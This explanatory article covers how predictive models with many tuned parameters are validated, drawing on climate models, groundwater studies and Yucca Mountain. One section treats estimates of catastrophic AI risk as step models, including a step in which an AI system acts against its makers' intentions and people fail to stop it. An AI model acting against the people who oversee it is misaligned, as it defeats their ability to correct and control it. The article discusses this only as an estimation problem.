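# Validating predictive models with many parameters, from climate projections to estimates of catastrophic AI risk

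## Why fitting the data does not show that a model is right

A predictive model is a set of equations or rules, usually a computer program, that turns assumptions about a system into an estimate of what the system will do. Scientists and engineers rely on such models when they cannot run the experiment, for example to project global warming, forecast an epidemic, or estimate the chance that a reactor core will melt. Some researchers now also estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, which has never happened before. All of these models contain numbers that nobody knows exactly. Where records exist, people usually choose some of those numbers so that the model agrees with the records. This makes the agreement hard to interpret, because the model may describe the system well, or it may contain several errors that cancel over the period covered by the data and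 stop cancelling later.

### Parameters, calibration and testing

A parameter is a number that somebody must measure, estimate or guess before the model can give an answer. *Models in the Geosciences* (Bokulich and Oreskes, 2017) distinguishes parameters, which the modeller supplies, from variables, which the model calculates. Some parameters, such as the acceleration due to gravity, cause little trouble, but others come to represent more than the quantity they are named after. The "bed roughness" in a river model nominally describes the size of the grains on the river bed, but where a tributary joins, modellers commonly raise it far above what the grains would justify, because the number also has to account for turbulence that the model leaves out.

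Calibrating a model means adjusting its parameters until its output matches known data. Climate scientists usually call this tuning. (For a forecaster, calibration instead means how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen.) Calibrating a model is legitimate, and it is often the only way to get a value for a parameter. But a match produced by adjustment is weaker evidence that the model is right than one that occurs without it, and the vocabulary of model testing exists largely to distinguish the two.

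Verification means checking that a program solves its own equations correctly. It is mostly debugging, and a fully verified program can still solve the wrong equations. Validation means testing whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, insisted that the modeller specify the purpose, performance criteria and context before testing, and the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) likewise ties the tolerable error to the intended use. The use matters because, as Bokulich and Oreskes point out, a river model calibrated for peak runoff may be useless for total runoff. Some, including Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, deny that anyone can validate a model of a natural system.

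A hindcast is a model run over a past period whose outcome was already known. An out-of-sample test compares a model with data that played no part in building or adjusting it. A hindcast of twentieth-century warming is an out-of-sample test only if nobody used that warming, openly or tacitly, to choose the parameters. That condition is hard to meet. Some hydrologists split their data, calibrating the model on one part and testing it on the rest, but Oreskes and colleagues observed that the model usually fits the held-back data poorly, so the modellers adjust the parameters again and those data become part of the calibration.

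Climate models, the main example here, divide the atmosphere and ocean into thousands of three-dimensional cells and solve physical equations for the movement of air, water and energy among them, step by step through time. The atmospheric cells are about 100 km across, according to LMD's *How does a climate model work?*, and most clouds are far smaller. So modellers add formulas, called parameterizations, that use a cell's temperature and humidity to estimate how much cloud it holds and how much rain falls. Most of the adjustable numbers are in these formulas. One sets how fast cloud ice falls. Three more appear in a common formula for the rate at which cloud water turns into rain, which *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record* (Song, Werapitiya and colleagues, 2025) gives as a × (cloud water)^b × (number of droplets)^−c. Modellers have to choose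 a, b and c because the physics of individual droplets does not determine them at the scale of a cell.

### Two settings that fit the same record

A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy budget imposed from outside, in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases exert a positive forcing. Aerosols, fine particles that come largely from pollution, exert a negative one, because they reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Sensitivity, in the simplest treatment, is the number of degrees of warming per watt of forcing. Then

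warming = sensitivity × (greenhouse forcing − aerosol cooling)

Suppose the world has warmed by 1.2 degrees and greenhouse forcing is known to be 3.0, but sensitivity and aerosol cooling are both uncertain. Here are two ways to set the uncertain values. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Sensitivity | Forcing today | Warming today | Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 5.0 and aerosols vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
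| Strong aerosols | 0.8 | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Weak aerosols | 0.5 | 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Both settings reproduce the observed warming exactly, but their projections, meaning predictions conditional on assumed inputs such as future emissions, differ by a degree and a half. Any other aerosol cooling A below 3.0 also fits exactly if the sensitivity is 1.2 / (3.0 − A), and the later warming is then 6.0 / (3.0 − A). The record gives one equation for two unknowns, sensitivity and aerosol cooling, so it cannot determine both. This problem, in which several models or parameter settings fit the same data, is called non-uniqueness.

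The same trade-off exists in real climate models. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the main obstacles to estimating sensitivity precisely, and cites a range for present aerosol cooling of 0.6 to 1.6 watts per square metre. With that range, the toy formula gives later warming of 2.5 to 4.3 degrees. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared a wide range of models and found that their total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two, and that the more sensitive models had smaller forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols.

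Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found a weaker version of the same pattern in the next generation of models and concluded that they simulate similar warming for different reasons. Only 7 of the 23 models included even the first of the known effects of aerosols on clouds. By Knutti's calculation, adding just 0.5 watts of extra aerosol cooling would break the match with observed warming, unless average sensitivity rose by at least 2 degrees. (Sensitivity here has its more usual meaning, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide; the models averaged 3.2 degrees.)

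*Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model* (Golaz, Horowitz and Levy, 2013) compares three versions of a climate model from GFDL, a United States government laboratory: the original and two alternatives made by changing uncertain cloud parameters within plausible limits. All three gave nearly the same climate for 1981–2000. But the cooling that aerosols cause through clouds differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre among them, and their warming over the twentieth century was 0.57 °C, 0.22 °C and roughly zero. Observed warming was between 0.53 and 0.59 °C. A modeller who checked only the present-day climate would have had no reason to prefer any of the three. One who chose the 0.57 °C version because it matched the observed warming might well have chosen the best model, but would need other data to test it, because the warming record had already been used to select it.

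Modellers probably do adjust clouds to match the observed warming to some extent. Knutti thought this plausible, and noted that knowledge of the observed warming can influence a model's development without anyone intending it. But Song and colleagues found that strong aerosol cooling tended to go with strong amplification of warming by clouds even in runs that nobody had tuned to the warming record. They used 262 runs of one atmospheric model, with 45 parameters varied, and traced the link to how efficiently clouds turn their water into rain, which affects both the cooling from aerosols and the way clouds respond to warming. They then fed 1,000 pairs of values for the two effects into a much simpler climate model. When the effects were linked in this way, 42% of the pairs reproduced the observed warming, against 28% when they were unrelated. The linked pairs that passed also left a wider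 range of future warming. So the physics itself can make a good fit both easier to get and less informative.

Knutti did not regard this as a scandal. If the warming record has helped to select the parameters, we should expect them to compensate for one another, and projections from settings that fit the record are still better than projections from settings that don't. But modellers can't count the fit as an independent check. The trade-off also leaves the case for human influence on the climate largely intact, because that case rests on the pattern of warming across regions and decades, which natural causes fail to reproduce even when researchers exaggerate their effects.

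### Overfitting, and what counts as a test

The problem in the aerosol example arises with only two uncertain parameters and perfectly accurate data. Models with many parameters, fitted to imperfect data, can also overfit, which means they match the measurement errors and chance fluctuations in a particular data set as well as its lasting features. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A line, which has two parameters, will narrowly miss most of them. A polynomial with ten coefficients will pass through every point exactly, but will often swing far from the trend just beyond them. It would also have passed through ten points drawn at random. Because the fit was guaranteed, it is not evidence for the polynomial, but an eleventh measurement would test it.

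In *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023) describe a form of this problem in climate modelling, which they call overtuning. Tuning a model to match a chosen set of measures as closely as possible can introduce errors in everything outside the set, and adding or removing one measure can produce a completely different "best" model. They instead discarded the parameter settings that missed their targets by more than a stated tolerance and kept the rest. With 18 free parameters and 14 targets, they made 630 short runs in three rounds and ended with nine acceptable settings. They then ran the full climate model of the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in Paris with four of these. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 3.7 to about 5.4 degrees, compared with 4.6 in the version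 that the institute had submitted to the international comparison. The settings that produced the least and the most warming both simulated the present climate about as well as the submitted version. According to Hourdin and colleagues, the institute could just as easily have submitted either one if its team had found it first.

More data help to the extent that they add independent tests, meaning comparisons in which the rival settings could have given different answers and whose results do not simply follow from one another. Suppose that greenhouse forcing and aerosol cooling in the toy model grew in step for a hundred years. Halfway through, greenhouse forcing was 1.5 and aerosol cooling was either 0.75 or 0.3. Both settings give 0.6 degrees. They agree in every other year too, so a hundred annual readings, or twelve hundred monthly ones, would separate them no better than a single reading.

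A long record may provide few tests of a model. Boardman and colleagues, for example, estimate sensitivity by reducing five decades of global temperatures to one number, the difference between the average for 1975–1985 and the average for 2014–2024. The period is a good choice because sulphur emissions, a major source of aerosols, peaked in the 1970s and fell from 1980 while greenhouse gases kept rising. If greenhouse forcing in the toy model rises to 3.5 and aerosols fall by a third, the strong-aerosol setting now gives 2.0 degrees and the weak-aerosol setting 1.55, a difference that temperature measurements can detect.

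A different kind of measurement can also help tell apart models that fit the same data, without waiting for more years of observations. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (Wang et al., 2021) found that, in a recent generation of climate models, global average temperature could not separate those with strong aerosol effects and high sensitivity from those with weak aerosol effects and low sensitivity. But human-made aerosols are concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere, so the strong-aerosol models warm the two hemispheres unequally. Observations from the mid to late twentieth century fitted the low-sensitivity models better. This is only one comparison, and it could mislead if the models share some other error in how they treat the hemispheres, but it helps tell them apart in a way that another century of global averages with the same mix of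 gases and aerosols would not.

### Randomness, unknown parameters and structural error

A model can match or miss the data for reasons that call for quite different remedies. One reason is randomness. Two runs of the same climate model with the same parameters will diverge if their starting conditions differ slightly, so randomness would remain even if modellers knew every parameter perfectly. They estimate its size with an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in starting conditions, parameters or the model itself. Hourdin and colleagues report that, of 33 runs of the Paris model that differed only in their starting state, five produced twentieth-century trends compatible with observations. If the institute had made a single run, chance would have largely decided whether the model looked good. Modellers have only one run of the real climate to observe, so they can't simply average out its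 random variation.

Uncertainty about parameters is different because the right measurements can reduce it. The aerosol example involves this kind of uncertainty, since the equation is assumed to be correct but the analyst does not know which numbers to put in it.

Structural error comes from the form of a model, and no choice of parameter values removes it. Modelers partly choose that form. Rival cloud schemes, for example, represent the same small-scale processes differently, and all of them do so imperfectly. Bokulich and Oreskes note that leaving a process out of a model amounts to giving it a value of zero. The standard example is the ozone hole over Antarctica, discovered in 1985. They recount that earlier models left out a class of chemical reactions that scientists thought unimportant, and so drastically underpredicted the loss of ozone.

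Calibrating a parameter can hide an error in the model's structure. The toy equation omits the extra energy that goes into warming the deep ocean. Knutti uses a fuller version that subtracts this flow, about 0.7 watts per square metre. With that term included, the sensitivity that fits 1.2 degrees of warming in the weak-aerosol setting rises from 0.5 to 1.2 / (2.4 − 0.7), or about 0.7. The earlier value fit the data perfectly only because it compensated for the missing term. Once the ocean has warmed enough to stop taking in heat, a forcing of 5.0 produces 3.5 degrees of warming, instead of the 2.5 predicted with the earlier sensitivity.

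In a full-sized model, structural error often shows up as a conflict between targets. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, describe how tuning can improve a model's temperatures while making its rainfall worse. The usual practice is to widen the tolerated error until some parameter setting passes. In their experiments with a 34-parameter atmospheric model, this pushed the parameters towards values that compensated for the model's faults. Their method instead detects the variables that no setting can match and drops them from the calibration. This keeps the parameters from compensating for the faults but does not fix the faults themselves. It also catches only structural errors that show up in the data, so it would have missed the toy model's missing ocean.

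### A catastrophe probability is a model too

An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe has the same structure as the models above when an analyst builds it from steps. For example, the analyst might estimate the probability that developers build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, that such a system would act against its makers' intentions, and that people would then fail to stop it, and multiply the three. Engineers use a similar method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate the chance of reactor accidents. Each step's probability is a parameter by Bokulich and Oreskes's definition, a quantity that the modeller specifies from outside the model.

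The same difficulties arise here. If each of the three probabilities is 0.3, the product is 2.7%, and if each is 0.7, it is 34%, so moderate disagreement about every step becomes a more than tenfold disagreement about the total. Different probabilities can also give the same total. With just two steps, one analyst could reach 9% by multiplying 0.9 by 0.1, and another by multiplying 0.3 by 0.3. If the event in the first step then happens, the first analyst's estimate rises to 10% and the second's to 30%, much as the results from the two aerosol settings diverged once the aerosols were gone.

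The list of steps can contain structural errors. A route to catastrophe that the analyst has not thought of gets a probability of zero, like the missing ozone chemistry. The estimate can also be too high, if the list omits a point at which people would have stepped in. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the analyst estimates each one assuming the earlier steps have happened. For example, a careless developer may be both more likely to build a dangerous system and less likely to catch it, and an analyst who judges the steps separately will then put the total too low.

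A climate modeller has only one history of warming to fit, which causes problems of its own, but an analyst estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has no comparable record. Because no such catastrophe has occurred, there is no frequency to calibrate the overall probability against, and its absence so far is consistent with many different estimates. The analyst can check some of the steps early, or look at how well the same forecasters have done on other questions, but either check needs a further argument to connect it to the catastrophe itself.

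### Where the views part

The arithmetic above is not in dispute, but people disagree about what a model can still be good for. One dispute is whether a model of an open system, one that influences outside the model can disturb, can be called "valid" for a stated use or not at all. Another is whether a prediction can be trustworthy when the parameters behind it are not. This may be possible if the data fix the combinations of parameters that affect the prediction and leave free only those that do not. For events without precedent, some hold that analysts should still state a probability, because decision-makers will assume one anyway. Others reply that a probability with so little support should not guide policy, at least on AI.

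This question is partly philosophical, but much of it is empirical. Did climate models that matched past data also predict later warming? When models disagree, does giving more weight to the ones that fit best improve the answer? Do fields that test their forecasts every day, such as weather forecasting, avoid the problem? Have risk estimates built by combining estimates for separate parts matched the accidents that followed? Can anyone check forecasts of AI risk before the outcome they concern?

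## The view that models of open systems cannot be validated

The strictest view of model testing comes from the earth sciences, where Oreskes and colleagues argued in 1994 that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, and that such models are useful mainly for guiding further study. Their examples came from groundwater and geochemistry. One of their chief concerns was the models the United States government hoped to use to show that nuclear waste buried in Nevada would stay in place for thousands of years.

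### The argument

"If p, then q" is a safe basis for prediction only when nothing outside the statement can interfere. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise her paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was an honest account of her plans, but it was incomplete. They call a system closed if nothing outside it can interfere in this way, and they think closed systems are hard to find outside mathematics and formal logic.

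In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes later listed three ways a model is open. The modeller may have framed the problem badly or left out something that matters, the equations may describe the process only roughly, and the parameters may not represent what they are supposed to. A groundwater model, for instance, needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock in each cell. The cells are metres to kilometres across, but the measurements usually come from much smaller samples. Drilling enough holes to measure every cell would change how the water flows.

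When a model of an open system fails a test, the failure may not show what is wrong. Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for the shift, did not find it, and many of them rejected his theory. The theory was right about the Earth's motion, but the astronomers had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

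A successful test raises a worse problem because, as in the aerosol example, different models can produce the same output and errors can cancel unnoticed. Concluding that a model is right because it matched the observations commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose an author stays home to revise her paper whenever it rains. Finding her at home revising does not prove that it is raining, since she may have decided to work through a fine day. A match with the past also does not guarantee a match with the future. Small errors in the inputs may make no visible difference over the decades of the record but a large one over centuries, and the system itself may change. Observations can therefore confirm a model, in the sense of supporting it to some degree, but they can never establish that it is right.

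### What applies to all science, and what only to tuned models

Most of this argument isn't specific to models. As Oreskes and colleagues say, their reasoning implies that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. That includes the theory astronomers use to predict eclipses, yet nobody thinks eclipse predictions are mainly a guide to further study. The argument shows that a model's predictions are uncertain, not that they are poor, and Oreskes later wrote that calling a model open is not the same as calling it bad.

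Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model becomes more probable as the confirming observations grow in number and variety, so we can ask how much a given match should raise that probability. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be right or wrong about the processes that matter, and that a right model would match the record nine times in ten. If a wrong model would match only one time in ten, a match raises the probability that the model is right from 50% to 90%, and three independent matches raise it above 99%. But if the modeller can adjust a wrong model until it matches eight times in ten, one match raises the probability to only 53%, and three raise it to 59%. In both of these invented cases, it is a fallacy to conclude from the match that the model is true, but the evidence is far stronger in the first.

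The argument therefore applies most strongly to tuning. Hydrologists who split their data tuned a model on the first half and called the comparison with the second half "verification". They usually adjusted the parameters again afterwards, so Oreskes and colleagues counted this as more calibration. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a scientific theory should aim at empirical adequacy, meaning agreement with what can be observed, rather than at truth. Oreskes and colleagues borrowed his term and wrote that a calibrated model is empirically adequate, but that its adequacy is "forced", because each new batch of data requires new adjustments.

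This criticism applies to what modellers did with the second half of the data and leaves open what they could do with it. A modeller who stops after the second comparison and reports the failure has carried out a real test. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) describes harder versions that the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed in 1986. In one, the modeller calibrates on wet years and tests on dry ones; in another, the modeller takes the parameters from a neighbouring river basin. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he had expected modellers to avoid these tests, because they knew their models would not pass.

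The record of groundwater predictions gives this view some support. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, used three case histories, from South Dakota, New Mexico and California, to argue that calibration does not yield a unique solution and that models can only be tested and invalidated. Konikow had also helped to develop the post-audit, in which researchers return to a prediction years later and compare it with what happened. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had either misunderstood how the system worked or failed to foresee a change in it, and several had calibrated on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five cases are few, and "accurately" can be a harsh standard, but these models had matched their historical data.

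Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied in the same year. They wrote that nobody seriously doubts that water is conserved, or that Darcy's law, the standard equation for flow through porous ground, holds in nearly all applications. They said that the parameters and the shape of the rock layers are uncertain, and that hydrologists gain confidence in these by testing against unseen data. According to Andréassian, de Marsily's group did not claim certainty, and Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that returning to old predictions was useful. Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "valid", which Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, said misleads the public, whatever caveats experts attach. USGS's *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) told the agency's staff to adopt the critics' vocabulary, but noted that changing the terms would not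 change how much confidence a model deserved.

### Yucca Mountain

The government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge, in unsaturated rock well above the water table. The Department of Energy had defined validation as showing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Its environmental assessment concluded that the site was "not disqualified", which Oreskes and colleagues took to mean that the site was presumed safe until proven otherwise. They thought the burden of proof should be on the modellers.

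Radioactive material could escape mainly through seeping water, so the assessment depended heavily on how much water came down through the mountain. *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2014) traces how estimates of this flow changed. In 1984 the analysts estimated that the present flow at the level of the waste was 0.1 or 0.5 millimetres a year. They chose the higher figure partly because simulations had shown that it was the largest flow consistent with the rock's pores being 50% to 70% full of water.

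That inference depended on how water was assumed to flow through the rock. One of the two flow models used in 1991 assumed that water moves mainly through the pores and enters the cracks only when the pores are nearly full. If so, half-empty pores mean that little water is coming down. But if water runs down the cracks and bypasses the pores, much more water can pass while the pores stay half empty. Government geologists had proposed a version of this second explanation in 1983, and by 1991 there was enough circumstantial evidence for it that the analysts based the other model on it.

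To allow for uncertainty about the amount of water, the 1991 assessment treated the flow as random, with an exponential distribution averaging 1 millimetre a year. This was supposed to cover a somewhat wetter future climate as well, but it gives less than a 1% chance of 5 millimetres or more. Ten years later, *Hydrology of Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001) cited studies that put the water entering the mountain at 5 to 10 millimetres a year in the present climate, with rapid flow through cracks in the hardest layers. This is ten to twenty times the higher of the 1984 figures. (The 1984 analysts had also tried flows of 5 and 20 millimetres, but only for a wetter future climate.) *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* (Nordstrom, 2012) quotes Bredehoeft's warning that sampling many parameter values does not make up for a wrong idea of how the system works.

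The same history also counts against the more sweeping version of the view. The estimates rose because people kept measuring, and the measurements could distinguish between competing models. For the 1998 assessment, analysts set their high case at three times their best estimate of the water entering the mountain, because anything larger would have contradicted the temperatures measured underground. The measurements ruled out some serious mistakes before anyone had buried any waste, though they did not show that the final model was true.

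The measurements needed interpreting too, and Oreskes and colleagues had made the general point that data contain assumptions of their own. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s released chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine, so finding it deep in the mountain would mean that some water had got there within about fifty years. Campbell (2003), in *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain*, found that the signal generally required a fault through the layer above, which supports the idea of fast local pathways. But researchers had inferred the bomb signal from ratios above about 1.25 atoms of chlorine-36 per trillion atoms of chloride, and Paces, Neymark and colleagues (2003), in *Chlorine-36 Validation Studies at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, set out to check those readings.

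The prediction that mattered covered at least 10,000 years, so no measurements could test it. Nordstrom recalls that participants at a 1994 Department of Energy meeting in Denver generally agreed that nobody could validate the models behind the overall safety assessment, and that they should stop using the word. The most popular replacement was "confidence-building". Some of the project's scientists answered that they could test the component models separately. Nordstrom agrees but replies that such tests still cover only short periods, and that the components affect one another in ways that do not appear when each is tested alone. This is a good reason for caution about the overall assessment, but the separate tests still have some value, since a component that fails on its own can hardly be trusted in combination.

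The department applied for a licence in 2008. The site is still designated in federal law, but *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that the licensing process is suspended and nobody has authorized construction. Patteson (2026), in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*, describes the site as abandoned. Unless that changes, nobody will be able to check the models against even the first few decades of the period they were built to predict.

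### Keeping every model that survives

The hydrologist Keith Beven accepts much of this criticism. He calls non-uniqueness equifinality, and he expects many models of the same river basin to remain acceptable. So he asks on what basis a model run should "survive invalidation", as he put it to Andréassian, rather than which model is best.

In practice he works much as Hourdin and colleagues did with the Paris climate model, rejecting every run that differs too much from the observations and making predictions with all the rest. He sets the limits before the runs, allowing for errors in the observations. If the remaining runs predict different futures, he reports the full range, which in the aerosol example earlier would be 2.5 to 4.3 degrees of later warming, instead of picking one setting that fits. If no run passes, the modeller learns that something is wrong with the model or the data,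 provided that nobody then widens the limits until one does.

Setting the limits takes judgement, because limits that are too loose accept poor models and limits that are too tight can reject a good one over a few bad rainfall measurements. Yucca Mountain suggests a more serious weakness, which is that rejecting parameter settings works only if at least one of the models under test has roughly the right structure. Anyone who had applied the rule there in 1984, with the flow model of the time, would have rejected every flow above 0.5 millimetres a year for failing to match the wetness of the rock, including the values that later studies supported.

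### Small errors in the equations

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argued that even a very nearly correct structure may not be enough. They imagined somebody forecasting the number of fish in a pond. Let x be the population now, as a fraction of the largest possible. In simplified form, the forecaster's model and the true rule for the next population are:

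model: y = 4x(1 − x)

truth: y − 0.02 × y(1 − y), with y calculated as in the model

When the model and the true system start from the same value, they never differ by more than 0.005 after one step. If both start at exactly 0.3, the model gives 0.022 after four steps and the true value is 0.025, which is still close. After eight steps the model gives 0.45 and the true value is 0.35, and after ten the model gives 0.04 and the true value is 0.35.

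Small differences in the starting state of a chaotic system grow quickly (the butterfly effect), so forecasters run ensembles of simulations from slightly different starting states and give probabilities. These ensembles do not correct for an error in the model's equation. Suppose the forecaster knows that the population starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001 and runs the model from many points in that range. After eight steps all the runs lie between 0.42 and 0.48, while the real population must be between 0.32 and 0.37. The forecast gives zero probability to every outcome that can actually happen, because every run contains the same small error in the equation. A bookmaker who used such forecasts to set odds would soon be ruined. Smith and his colleagues call this sensitivity to small errors in the equation the hawkmoth effect.

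In practice, they were arguing against giving decision-makers detailed probabilities. In related papers, Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth criticized the British government's 2009 climate projections, which gave probabilities for areas 25 km across as far ahead as the 2080s. They did not dispute that people are warming the planet.

William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, replied that one example cannot support a general warning, and that how much a structural error matters depends on what the modeller wants to know. In the pond example, the model fails completely at the eighth step, but over a long period its average population is 0.5, compared with about 0.4975 under the true rule. The model would therefore work well for someone who wanted the average. Climate projections are mostly about averages and how they respond to a change in forcing, so a failure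 to forecast one particular moment is little evidence against them.

In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg argue that the theorems cited for the hawkmoth effect are much weaker than an equivalent of chaos for equations would require. In a chaotic system, almost every nearby starting state quickly leads to a different outcome. The equivalent for equations would be that almost every nearby equation quickly spoils the forecast. The theorems show that some nearby equation behaves differently in kind, but not that most do, or how soon the difference would matter.

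These replies defeat the claim that any small structural error ruins a nonlinear model's probabilities, but they do not show that a particular model's probabilities are reliable. A small change to a model can also alter its long-run behaviour. If the 4 in the pond model becomes 3.82, the population wanders irregularly, but at 3.83 it settles into a cycle of three repeating values. And the structural errors in real climate models, especially in how they represent clouds, are not tiny. Only the record can show whether averages from such models are reliable, and a later section covers the record of climate models.

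Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world where the model is perfect and researchers can compute precise probabilities without asking whether they apply to the real world. Their paper, *Escape from Model-Land*, describes two ways out. If the same kind of forecast can be checked repeatedly, as with tomorrow's weather, forecasters can compare a long series of predictions with what happened. If it can't, experts have to judge how far to trust the model and state the chance that it will mislead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made a similar expert judgement in 2013, when it gave a range of future warming that covered 90% of the model results a probability of only at least 66%. That is more honest than repeating the 90%, but the size of the reduction was also a judgement, and for a forecast that can be checked only once, there is no series of earlier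 outcomes to test it against.

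## The view that a model can be tested for a stated purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker agrees with Oreskes and colleagues that nobody can establish the truth of a model of a natural system, but she thinks truth is the wrong thing to try to establish. Modellers simplify some processes and leave out others, so they know from the start that their model is partly false, and it makes little sense to collect evidence for or against the whole of it. In *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, Parker (2009) argued that when a climate model fits the observations, the fit may support the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a particular use. People who regard the model itself as confirmed tend to trust its other results too, including ones the test had no bearing on. Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, called this "confidence creep".

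### Writing the hypothesis down

*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the view. In the sense that usually matters, a model is adequate for a purpose if a particular kind of user, using a particular method in particular circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose with it. One example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along a coast. The hypothesis to test is that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, working in their usual way and in a climate like today's, will very likely predict correctly whether the surge at particular places will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours. The same model might be inadequate for forecasters with poorer data about the hurricane.

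The purpose also has to include the error the user can tolerate, as Winsberg and Harvard (2024) point out for climate models in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*. Here are two invented hypotheses about one climate model. Under each, the user is very likely to get an answer within the stated error.

| | Global temperature | Rain in one valley |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Change in average surface temperature | Change in average winter rainfall |
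| Accuracy | Within 0.3 °C | Within 5% of today's rainfall |
| Region | The whole Earth | A valley 20 km long and 5 km wide |
| Period | From 2001–2020 to 2041–2060 | From 2001–2020 to 2041–2060 |
| User and method | Climate scientists who average several runs, using the emissions that actually occur | Engineers planning a reservoir, who take the average of the same runs for the grid cell containing the valley |

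The temperature hypothesis could be true and the rainfall hypothesis false. The Earth's average temperature depends mainly on how much energy enters and leaves the planet. If the model moves too much heat from one region to another, one will be too cold and the other too warm, but the average may hardly change. Errors in the valley's rainfall are much less likely to cancel. If the model sends winter storms 200 km too far north, it may miss most of the valley's rain. A 100 km cell also covers a hundred times the area of the valley, so the model smooths out the hills that make air rise and drop its rain. Chance variation between decades is also larger in a single valley than over the whole Earth.

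Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker (2020), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, warn that even impressive past successes may be little evidence that a model suits a purpose involving different processes or finer detail. Winsberg and Harvard report that scientists still disagree about whether climate models are adequate for projecting regional rainfall. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave less weight to some recent models, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other quantities.

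A very crude model can also be adequate for some purposes. Winsberg and Harvard describe one that treats the Earth as a uniform sphere and calculates the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. The result is about −18 °C, but the real average is about 15 °C. The model is too inaccurate to forecast temperature, but it explains why the Earth doesn't heat up indefinitely. A warmer body radiates more energy, so warming stops once outgoing energy equals incoming energy.

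Parker allows that a model may be adequate because its errors cancel, provided they also cancel in the intended use. In the aerosol example, suppose the strong-aerosol setting is correct. The weak-aerosol setting is then adequate as long as greenhouse gases and aerosols grow in step, but not for a future without aerosols.

The approach assumes that whoever evaluates the model knows what it is for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this assumption can fail when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Her case comes from research on microbes, but the reservoir engineers are in much the same position if they download projections from a modelling centre that doesn't know about their valley.

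### What makes a test informative

Sometimes people can test adequacy directly. A wind farm's operator, for example, can check whether a model predicts the farm's output accurately enough by comparing its predictions with the actual output on a sample of days. Nobody can do this for climate projections under several emissions paths, since at most one of the paths will happen. Evaluators then have to rely on indirect tests, which vary widely in what they can show.

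A test is informative only if an inadequate model would probably fail it. *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests?* (Curry, 2011) quotes at length an article by the philosopher Joel Katzav, who took this idea from Karl Popper. Popper called such tests severe. The climate models behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) simulated the warming of the late twentieth century fairly well, so Katzav concluded that the same warming would not seriously challenge the next generation of models. He thought the warming of the late 1930s and early 1940s would make a better test, because the earlier models had simulated it badly. That test might be misleading, though, because a good model could miss the warming if much of it was due to chance.

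The modellers should also not have used the data in tuning. Katzav would give no credit to a match produced by tuning. That is a little too strict, because tuning data can still count against a rival that fails to match them at any setting. For example, the pattern of recent warming counts against the explanation that the warming has purely natural causes.

Finally, the behaviour under test has to depend on the same processes as the prediction. Parker considers a model of how radioactive material would spread after an accident at a particular reactor. Scientists want to test the model before any accident happens, so they might check it against the spread of other substances in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success gives only weak support, because hills change the way air moves. The comparison of the two hemispheres described earlier is a better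 test in this respect, because it depends on how strongly aerosols cool the climate, which is where the rival settings differ.

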